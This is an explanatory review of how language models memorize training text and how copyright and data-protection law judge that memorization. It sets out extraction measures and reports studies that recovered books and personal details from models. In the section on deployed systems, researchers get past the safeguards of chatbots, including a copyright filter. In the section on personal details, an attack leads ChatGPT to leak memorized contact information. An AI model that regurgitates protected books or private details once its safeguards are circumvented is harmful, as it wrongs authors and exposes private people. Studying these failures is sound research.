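# Model memorization in computer science and in law: where the definitions of harm diverge and why it matters

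## How models learn text, and what copyright and data protection law ask

A machine-learning model memorizes training data when it encodes specific pieces of that data closely enough that someone can recover exact or near-exact copies from the model. Models can memorize images, music and computer code as well as text. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that every large generative model memorizes some of its training data. Researchers long studied memorization mainly as a privacy and security problem. It also became a copyright question when companies trained commercial models on copyrighted books and newspapers.

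The professions that now deal with it do not ask the same thing. A researcher asks whether a piece of training text can come back out of the model. Copyright law asks whether someone copied protected expression, and data protection law asks whether information relates to an identifiable person. Five cases pull these questions apart:

1. From a prompt of a few words, a model completes the opening chapter of a novel word for word.
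2. A model recites a text that anyone may copy, such as a standard software licence or a work in the public domain.
3. A model gives out a private person's phone number, which appeared once in its training data.
4. A model accuses a real, named person of a crime. The accusation is false, and no training document contains it.
5. A model writes a new story that reuses another author's protected character and plot in fresh words.

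The novel and the public-domain text resemble real experiments. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's first few words. They also recovered passages of the King James Bible. Llama models could even reproduce the copyright notice of a novel published after their training ended, because publishers print much the same notice in many books.

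### How a language model stores and produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a large collection of numbers called weights; the "70B" in Llama's name stands for about 70 billion of them. During training, a program goes through an enormous body of text, has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

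Given a stretch of text, a trained model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the longer text goes back into the model for the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small differences between computers. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so after "Harry" it may produce "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

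Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and decoded greedily. At every step one token had a very high probability, and after several steps the output was verbatim text from the first *Harry Potter* book. The sustained concentration of probability on one continuation, more than the completed surname, points to memorization, because ordinary prose leaves many continuations open. They also tried the opening of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. The model produced plausible prose that included the hero's name, which was not in the prompt, but it did not reproduce the book's text. So the model had learned something from the novel but, as far as this test could show, had not memorized its wording.

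The decoding method affects what a test finds, because probabilities multiply along a passage. Suppose that at each of 50 tokens the model gives the book's next token a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding then returns the passage on every run, while sampling returns it exactly with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 200 runs. But if at one point the book's token has a probability of 40% and another token has 60%, greedy decoding will never reproduce the passage, though sampling sometimes will. Much early research used greedy decoding and, as Lemley and Cooper point out, missed memorized text for this reason. Saying that a model "can output" a passage therefore means little without specifying the prompt, the decoding method and the number of attempts, and researchers have built formal measures around these.

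A technician can identify the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary file, but even the people who built a model generally cannot yet say which weights encode which text. Researchers therefore mostly infer memorization from what the model outputs. Whether a model that can output a text also contains that text has since become a legal dispute of its own.

Most people use language models only through deployed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which combine a model with filters, instructions and other software. That software may refuse a prompt, or check an answer against a database of copyrighted works and withhold a match. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama, choose the decoding method and run it without filters. So when a chatbot doesn't output memorized text, the reason may be only that a filter blocks it, even though the model has memorized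 a great deal.

### Where the law may find a wrong

Cooper and colleagues identify three issues in the American copyright suits over language models: whether developers may copy works to train a model, whether the trained model is itself a copy of those works or a work derived from them, and whether its output reproduces them. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI. Most challenge the training, and a growing number challenge the output. Courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when judges in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contained copies. Courts can decide each issue separately, so a court may accept the training as lawful and still find that a particular output infringes copyright.

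In the United States, a copyright claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work (*Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, 2026). *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for infringement by generative AI. First, the material must be protected expression, which excludes facts, ideas and anything in the public domain. Second, there must be copying in the legal sense. Someone with access to the work must have embodied it in a material object stably enough that people can perceive or reproduce it, which lawyers call "fixation", and the result must be substantially similar to the protected parts. Two writers who arrive at the same sentence independently have not copied each other. Third, the use must not fall under an exception.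 The main American exception is fair use, a flexible standard that courts apply case by case and that the defendant must establish. The EU has no such general standard, but its text and data mining exception permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. A claim also concerns particular works, and Cooper and colleagues observe that research on how much a model memorizes on average does not show whether it memorized the plaintiff's book.

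Data protection law protects people rather than works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which RGPD's *Article 4 Definitions* gives as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Processing means any operation on such data, including collecting and storing it. The main duties fall on the controller, whom ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* describes as the one who decides why and how data is processed. A controller needs a lawful ground for processing, such as the person's consent or the controller's own legitimate interest, even if nobody complains. Individuals also have rights against the controller, which include access, rectification and erasure according to CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, the text published by Luxembourg's data protection authority. The definition of personal data sets no minimum length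 and applies regardless of who wrote the information. It also covers false information, since the right to rectification would otherwise have little point.

EU governments want to change part of this. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that would amend the GDPR to state that developers may process personal data to build and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. These proposals are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

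### What the word "memorization" hides

The term "memorization" came from machine learning, and it suggests a student learning a poem by heart. Lemley and Cooper call the choice of word unfortunate. A model contains no files laid out as in a database, but its weights demonstrably encode enough to reproduce the wording of some passages. Lawyers who take the term literally may conclude that a model stores all the text it was trained on. Others mistakenly conclude from the absence of files that it stores nothing.

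Computer scientists also err when they treat the successful recovery of training data from a model as proof of legal copying. Haviv and colleagues attribute this partly to the recovery methods, which researchers designed to show that a model holds some information about its training data. That information matters for privacy, but the methods do not distinguish protected expression from facts or stock phrases. The word "copy" can also mislead engineers, because copyright law gives it a technical meaning that it does not have in everyday use.

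Litigants mix the technical and legal vocabularies. In its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the *New York Times* inferred from GPT-4's ability to recite its articles that the models embody "many unauthorized copies" of them. Music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic quoted an internal report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Authors Alliance, an American organization for authors, cites both examples. In the technical sense, the internal remark concerns what the weights encode. Showing that this amounts to unlawful copying requires a separate legal argument.

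Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions to stop this slippage. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means, including ones not yet invented. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to generate such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. (Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for unintended reproduction.) Memorization thus happens during training and is a property of the model, while extraction and regurgitation happen when someone uses it.

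A valid extraction shows that the model memorized the text, but a failed attempt does not rule out memorization, because a different prompt or decoding method might have succeeded. Output can also match a text without being an extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which the chatbot then copies from the prompt.

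Extraction is regurgitation that the user intends, and that intention has already become a point of dispute. The *Times* alleged that GPT models repeat its articles when given the right prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the newspaper strategically left out of its complaint whether the prompts were meant to produce that result. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product in a way that was "not typical or allowed user activity". It would be relevant to that argument how often users get regurgitated text without seeking it, but Lemley and Cooper report that researchers have seldom studied this in language models and understand it poorly.

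The definitions also leave out much that a layperson would call copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two generated images. In the first, the image model Stable Diffusion, prompted with the name Ann Graham Lotz, returned a slightly grainier version of a photograph of her from its training set. They count this as memorization. The second, by OpenAI's DALL·E 3, shows Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. Anyone would recognize Vader, but the image is not a near-exact copy of anything in the training data, so they class it as generalization.

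## How researchers define and measure memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition covers reconstruction by any means, so nobody can run it as a test. Researchers use narrower definitions that a program can check. These definitions have similar names, but a passage can easily count as memorized under one and not under another.

### Matching output against training text

The most common test is discoverable extraction. A tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with exactly the suffix. Each part is typically 50 tokens long and the decoding is greedy, so each passage is tried once and counts as either extracted or not. Because the tester needs the training text, the test measures what a model will output to someone who already has the start of a document. It is therefore more useful to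 a newspaper checking for its own articles than to a stranger looking for secrets.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training passage as extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. The researchers prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occur in the training data. In an earlier study of OpenAI's GPT-2, researchers had looked up suspicious output on the web by hand and confirmed only about 600 memorized passages, while tests of discoverable memorization on many models suggested that they memorize roughly 1% of their training data. Most of that gap arose because the earlier attacks produced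 far more training text than anyone had been able to recognize.

In their GPT-2 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) also introduced eidetic memorization. A string is k-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation and it appears in at most k training examples. A phone number from a single web page would have k = 1, while a standard software licence, which appears in thousands of code repositories, would meet the definition only for a very large k. The value of k indicates how rare the string was in the training data, and so how likely it is to be private, but not how readily the model produces it. Many models will repeat any sentence on request, so almost any string is extractable under a literal reading of the definition, a problem that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) discuss at length in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*.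 Carlini's team knew this and avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

### Definitions built on retraining and compression

Counterfactual memorization measures how much training on one example changes a model's behavior on that example. Researchers train many models on random portions of the data and score how well each one predicts the example. They then subtract the average score of the models trained without the example from the average score of those trained with it. A large difference means that the models could hardly have learned the text from anything else. The results can look odd to a lawyer. A standard licence would score near zero even if every model reproduced it perfectly, because a model trained without one copy would still have trained on thousands of others. The opening of a much-quoted novel could score low for the same reason. The method also requires training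 the model many times, which is probably too expensive for the largest models.

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training set, and it works even if nobody can extract the text from the model. The strongest attacks train reference models with and without the text and check which group the tested model resembles. A convincing positive would help an author prove that a developer used a book, but it would not show whether anyone could extract even one sentence. Strong evidence also requires training many reference models. Cooper and colleagues explain in *First Principles* that with 256 reference models, ranking the scores cannot certify a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. To claim a lower rate, researchers have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

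Compression-based definitions rest on the idea that if a short prompt elicits a longer text, the difference must come from the weights. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) divide the length of the target text by the length of the shortest prompt they can find that elicits it, and they count the text as memorized if the ratio exceeds 1. An algorithm searches for the prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. The *First Principles* team tried this on Llama 2 13B. A 14-token prompt elicited a 17-token saying of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a ratio of 1.21. But a 22-token prompt also elicited a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. That ratio, 1.05, only narrowly passes, and the team had relaxed the success condition because the published code often approved prompts that did not reproduce the target.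 Even so, the prompt contained several words of Brunson's remark, which the definition allows.

Researchers have also estimated how much a model can memorize in total. John Morris and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Lemley and Cooper warn against applying this figure to commercial models, since it comes from small models trained under very specific conditions. Total capacity also does not show which texts a model has memorized.

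### Extraction as a probability

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a training passage that greedy decoding misses. The researchers prompted the open model Pythia 12B with the passage's first 50 tokens. Over the next 50, the model ranked the true token first at every position except the 37th, where it ranked the true token second. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't reproduce the suffix, but sampling returns all of it with a probability of 16.2%.

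Probabilistic extraction replaces a yes-or-no result with the extraction probability q, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt reproduces the target passage exactly. To calculate q without drawing thousands of samples, the tester runs the whole passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each true token given the tokens before it, adjusts these probabilities for the decoding method, and multiplies them. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 passages by also generating 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed.

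If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p,

which, solved for the number of attempts, gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If q = 0.001, an even chance of seeing the passage at least once requires n to be at least log(0.5) / log(0.999) = 692.8, or 693 samples. A 95% chance requires 2,995 samples, and 1,000 samples give only about a 63% chance. For the Pythia passage, where q is 16.2%, a 95% chance requires 17 samples. These figures assume the same prompt and settings each time, so they don't apply when someone keeps changing the prompt.

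Other researchers have adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes it, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

For their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its extraction probability, q, was at least 0.1%. Even this low threshold requires the model to give the true tokens a probability of about 87% each, on (geometric) average. At 90% per token, doubling a passage from 50 to 100 tokens cuts q from about 0.5% to about 0.0027%, so two extraction probabilities are comparable only if the passages are equally long. To cover a whole book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, used the first half as the prompt and the second as the target, and moved the window forward ten characters, repeating this to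 the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 such windows. A book's "coverage" is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one successful target. Every window's prompt supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so a coverage of 50% does not mean that someone can print half the book from one prompt.

### Near-verbatim copies and beam search

Exact tests miss a copy that differs from the original by even a single space. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations close to the original to get a near-verbatim probability. They measure closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and they allow five edits in 50 tokens. The exact text is one of these continuations,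 so the sum can never be smaller than the exact probability. In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the output of Llama 2 70B differed from the reference text only in the space after a dash. An exact test would have missed the passage, but its near-verbatim probability was about 78%.

The probability that a model produces a passage either exactly or with small differences is often much larger than the probability of the exact text alone. For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text with a probability of 14.3% and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Those three total 35.8%, and a fuller search raised the total to at least 71.6%. Some passages have an exact probability of zero because the sampling method considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and the original contains a token outside that group. This may happen, for example,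 when the model has learned an edition of the book with different spelling or punctuation.

On passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, the choice of test changed the share that counted as extracted by a factor of four:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
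| Extraction probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The near-verbatim sum is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Estimating the sum by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used beam search, a decoding method that tracks several unfinished continuations at once. Their version extends each of 20 candidates by its 40 most probable next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable results, and repeats. After the last token, it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. Adding the probabilities of those within five edits of the original gives a lower bound on the true sum and takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

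Beam search also changes what a low extraction probability means in practice. It is deterministic, so the same prompt always returns the same candidates, and it selects passages by how they rank against competitors, however small their probability. A 50-token passage with a q of 0.1% ranks very high. Any token other than the model's most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would put the whole passage below 0.1%. The passage therefore contains at most nine of them, and it tends to stay near the top of the ranking throughout the search. Sampling returns the passage about once in a thousand attempts, whereas beam search will often return it, or a near copy, on the first attempt and every later one.

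*First Principles* measured the effect on *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B. Beam search recovered 17.1% of the novel near-verbatim, including 2.3% that 100,000 samples per passage would probably have missed. A person without the book would have to pick the right continuation from as many as 800 candidates, but the top-ranked candidates alone covered 13.6% of the novel. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but ordinary chatbot users don't see.

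### When a match is evidence of memorization

A model that writes good English will sometimes reproduce a phrase from a book by chance, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose that threshold after comparing their largest training sets with news articles written after the sets' cutoff. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. Cooper calls 50 tokens the field standard, though the developers of Pythia used 32. Cooper also co-wrote most of the papers that established or refined these tests, so the papers' agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

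Length is only a proxy for improbability. Any capable model will continue "I love you I love you" for 50 tokens, whatever was in its training data. A more general safeguard is a negative control, which runs the same test on text the model cannot have seen. *First Principles* first demonstrated this on an absurd case, asking a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages it was given word for word. The chatbot correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages from after its training, so the first figure is not evidence of extraction.

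They then tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. With ten-token targets, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

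Controls can also set the threshold for a probabilistic test. The tester picks an acceptable false-positive rate, say 0.1%, and counts a training passage as memorized only if its extraction score is higher than the fifth-highest score among the 5,000 unseen passages. This threshold was 0.95 for ten-token targets, so only near-certain output qualified, and about 0.000009 for 50-token targets. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the unseen passages resemble the training passages in everything except having been in the training data, which nobody can fully ensure.

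Because a copyright claimant cares about one book rather than a random sample, the team also paired four individual books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025). They removed quotations of older text from the later books, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and set each threshold at the highest probability among the remaining 50-token passages. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so even the most predictable unseen passage had a probability of at most about one in a billion trillion.

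By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. Users will never see much of that memorized text because the model is so unlikely to produce it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The team therefore proposes to redefine extractable memorization so that a passage counts only if it clears the threshold set by matched text and some procedure can produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3% for exact copies and 18.7% for near-verbatim ones. Readers told that a model has "memorized" some percentage of a book need to know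 which of these measures was used.

The higher figure depends on a thin baseline. One later book per author sets the bar, and because the researchers took its highest score and did not sample from a population, they can attach no false-positive rate to the result. The finding does survive a much stricter bar: when they required scores five orders of magnitude above the threshold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified. (The weakest passages that count under this stricter rule have probabilities of at most 10⁻¹⁶, depending on the book.)

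Ken Liu and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from controls. They found that models can complete text word for word even when it was not in their training data, and concluded that such completions are unreliable evidence that a text was in the training data. *First Principles* replies that their supposedly unseen text included near-duplicates of training data, such as famous passages of the US Constitution. This reply works well for explaining where the model got the wording. It is less useful for proving that a developer used one particular file, since the model may have learned the same words from another copy.

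### What the measures leave out

The tests count both the novel's opening chapter and the standard licence as memorized if the model recites them. The scores don't reflect whether a text has an owner who may object to copying, as the novel does, or is free for anyone to copy, as the licence is. Eidetic and counterfactual measures might distinguish the two, but only by the number of copies in the training data, which has no fixed relation to copyright. For example, the King James Bible and a current bestseller can both appear on thousands of websites.

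A person's phone number fails the usual test for memorization because it is much shorter than 50 tokens, even though it is enough to reach them. Comparing it with matched controls could still show that the model memorized it. Ten digits allow up to ten billion combinations, so a model has almost certainly memorized the number if it gives it a high probability after the person's name, far above what it gives to comparable numbers that were not in its training data. But this comparison does not show whether the number still reaches anyone.

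The false accusation does not count as memorization, however badly it damages the person named, because no training text matches it. The new story about a protected character does not count either, because a test that allows five edits in 50 tokens detects copies with altered punctuation and spelling but not a retelling in new words.

The measures also do not determine how much extraction is too much. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p, since a developer might tolerate easy extraction of stock phrases but not of personal information. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues present 0.1% as a threshold for scientific evidence and suggest that the law may need a different one, because a text that takes thousands of prompts to appear once may do little harm. Cooper notes that whether the model memorized a book is a separate question from whether such a copy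 could replace a sale of it. Answering the second question requires evidence about readers and prices as well as tokens.

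## What has been extracted from models

### Books in open-weight models

On average, language models reproduce very little of their training data. Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent and that Meta used to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages, but almost all of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and of the first *Harry Potter* book. Defendants in copyright suits rely on averages like the 0.6% figure when they call memorization a rare bug.

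The researchers found this by testing 200 books one at a time on 14 open-weight models. They drew 100 of the books from Books3 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, among them popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Because of the hand-picked half, the sample doesn't show what share of all books a model memorizes. It does show how far apart two books can be. The table gives coverage, the share of a book extracted in pieces, at three minimum extraction probabilities:

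| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

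Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is 96.3% at the study's lowest probability threshold, 0.1%. For more than two-fifths of the novel, the model returns the exact words at least half the time. For more than half of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, it does so at least 25% of the time.

Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates are both named plaintiffs against Meta. Using the matched-book test in *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. No model in the study had memorized even 0.4% of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Proof that a developer trained on a book is therefore weak evidence that the model memorized it.

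The models reproduced little of most of the 200 books, as with Kadrey's. From David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*, for example, they produced little besides the copyright notice. They tend to reproduce much more of popular books, plausibly because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. A model can therefore reproduce parts of a novel even if its developer never had a copy of the novel.

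Models of similar size also differ in how much they memorize. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, against 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so the gap may come from the data, the training method or both. Among Meta's models, which all trained on Books3, newer versions generally memorized more than older ones of about the same size. Larger models usually memorize more than smaller ones, but not for every book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

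Some low scores are partly due to short prompts. Prompts of 50 tokens recovered about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens recovered nearly 80%. Even the 800-token prompts recovered only the copyright notice and popular quotations from Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which was published after the model's training, so longer prompts did not simply make the text easier to guess.

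These tests all prompt the model with real text from the book. To find out whether a model could produce a whole novel on its own, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time, with its own output as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading there. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and other formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

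The model can complete the whole novel, not only its opening chapter, so the first test case understates what is possible for this book and this model. The researchers call the result an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested.

### What exact matching missed

The coverage figures count only exact matches. In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and counted matches with up to five token edits. They could extract 240 passages from the 7B model, 535 from the 13B model and 4,324 from the 70B model. An exact test would have missed 1,606 of the 70B model's passages, or 37%.

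Most of the missed passages were not borderline cases. The probability of generating a near-verbatim copy averaged 8.6%, or about once in twelve attempts. For 1,289 of these passages, the probability of generating an exact copy was zero.

Older exact-match results can't be corrected by a fixed factor, because how much they miss depends on the text and the model. Larger Llama 2 models spread more of their probability over slightly different versions of *Gatsby*, while larger Pythia models concentrate more of theirs on the exact wording of emails from the energy company Enron. Nearly half of the Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 7B had zero probability of being reproduced exactly. The published coverage of most books is probably too low, and the shortfall would have to be measured for each book.

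### Books in deployed systems

Filters and limited access make chatbots harder to test. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four deployed systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied the first sentence or two of a book, asked the system to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, so they probably missed some copied text. For the first *Harry Potter* book they obtained:

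| System | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, which generally took many more attempts with GPT-4.1 than with Claude. Gemini has a filter against reciting copyrighted material, which the researchers had to work around in the later stages.

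The table does not rank the systems, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, by which point it had copied about 3,200 words. Further runs showed that starting at later chapters can extract other memorized text. The 4.0% therefore measures how much text one procedure extracted despite the safeguards, and the model may have memorized much more.

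Results again varied by book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States, as in the second test case. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. But even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

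None of the four companies has published its full training data, so the claim that it included these books is based on the length of the matches. The researchers ran one negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, and all four systems failed to continue even its opening. One control book would be weak evidence if the matches were short phrases, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than memorization for unbroken passages of several thousand words.

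GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* scored zero, but it retold part of the book, largely in different words. Where George R. R. Martin writes "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees", then narrated the same knight's fight with the same inhuman enemies. This is close to the fifth test case, the new story that reuses a protected character and plot, but an extraction test records it as a failure to extract. Ahmed and colleagues often saw such retellings from all four systems but did not measure how common they were.

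The researchers notified the companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app, but the procedure still worked on some systems. The figures may not apply to later models. If the trend in the Llama family holds elsewhere, newer models have memorized more, but better filters may reduce how much of it they output. Further training may also make a finished model output memorized books, as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports, though Cooper and colleagues object that the study relies on matches too short to rule out that the model predicted the text without having memorized it.

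### Personal details

Unlike someone copying a novel, a stranger looking for a private person's phone number has no original text to use as a prompt. Nasr and colleagues compared extraction with and without such text on the open model GPT-Neo 6B. The model completed 5,010 passages in their sample when prompted with the text that preceded each one. Prompts made from random Wikipedia snippets extracted 1,799 of these, about 36%, after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens, along with 618 memorized passages that the first test had missed. A stranger can therefore extract a good part of what a model has memorized, but has little control over which part.

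The 2021 study of GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorized passages. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and recovered more than 10,000. Their attack made the system abandon its usual conversational style. The recovered passages contained personal details of dozens of people, including an email signature with its owner's contact information.

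To measure how often the attack revealed personal details, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for phone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, social media accounts, names and birthdays, and checked each match against nine terabytes of web text. They confirmed memorized personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Because the outputs came from the attack, this figure does not measure how often ordinary chats reveal such details. It also counts a name the same as a home address, although the two expose a person to very different risks.

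Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% really did. The details in the rest matched nothing in the web text, so the model had either invented them or learned them from pages outside that collection. The false accusation in the fourth test case would fall into this group.

The study is relevant to the phone number in the third test case because it shows that a chatbot can release real contact details to a stranger. It tells us less about a number that appeared only once in training, because Nasr and colleagues found that passages with many duplicates are easier to extract, and the 16.9% figure does not distinguish details that appeared once from those copied across many websites.

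A routine privacy check would have missed most of this memorized text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under attack and prompted it normally with the beginning of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. Chatbot training had evidently hidden the memorized text without removing it.

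OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5, and the attack did not work on the other deployed models that Nasr and colleagues tried, so their percentages describe one system in 2023. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether extraction attacks that work in one language also work in another.

### Ordinary use

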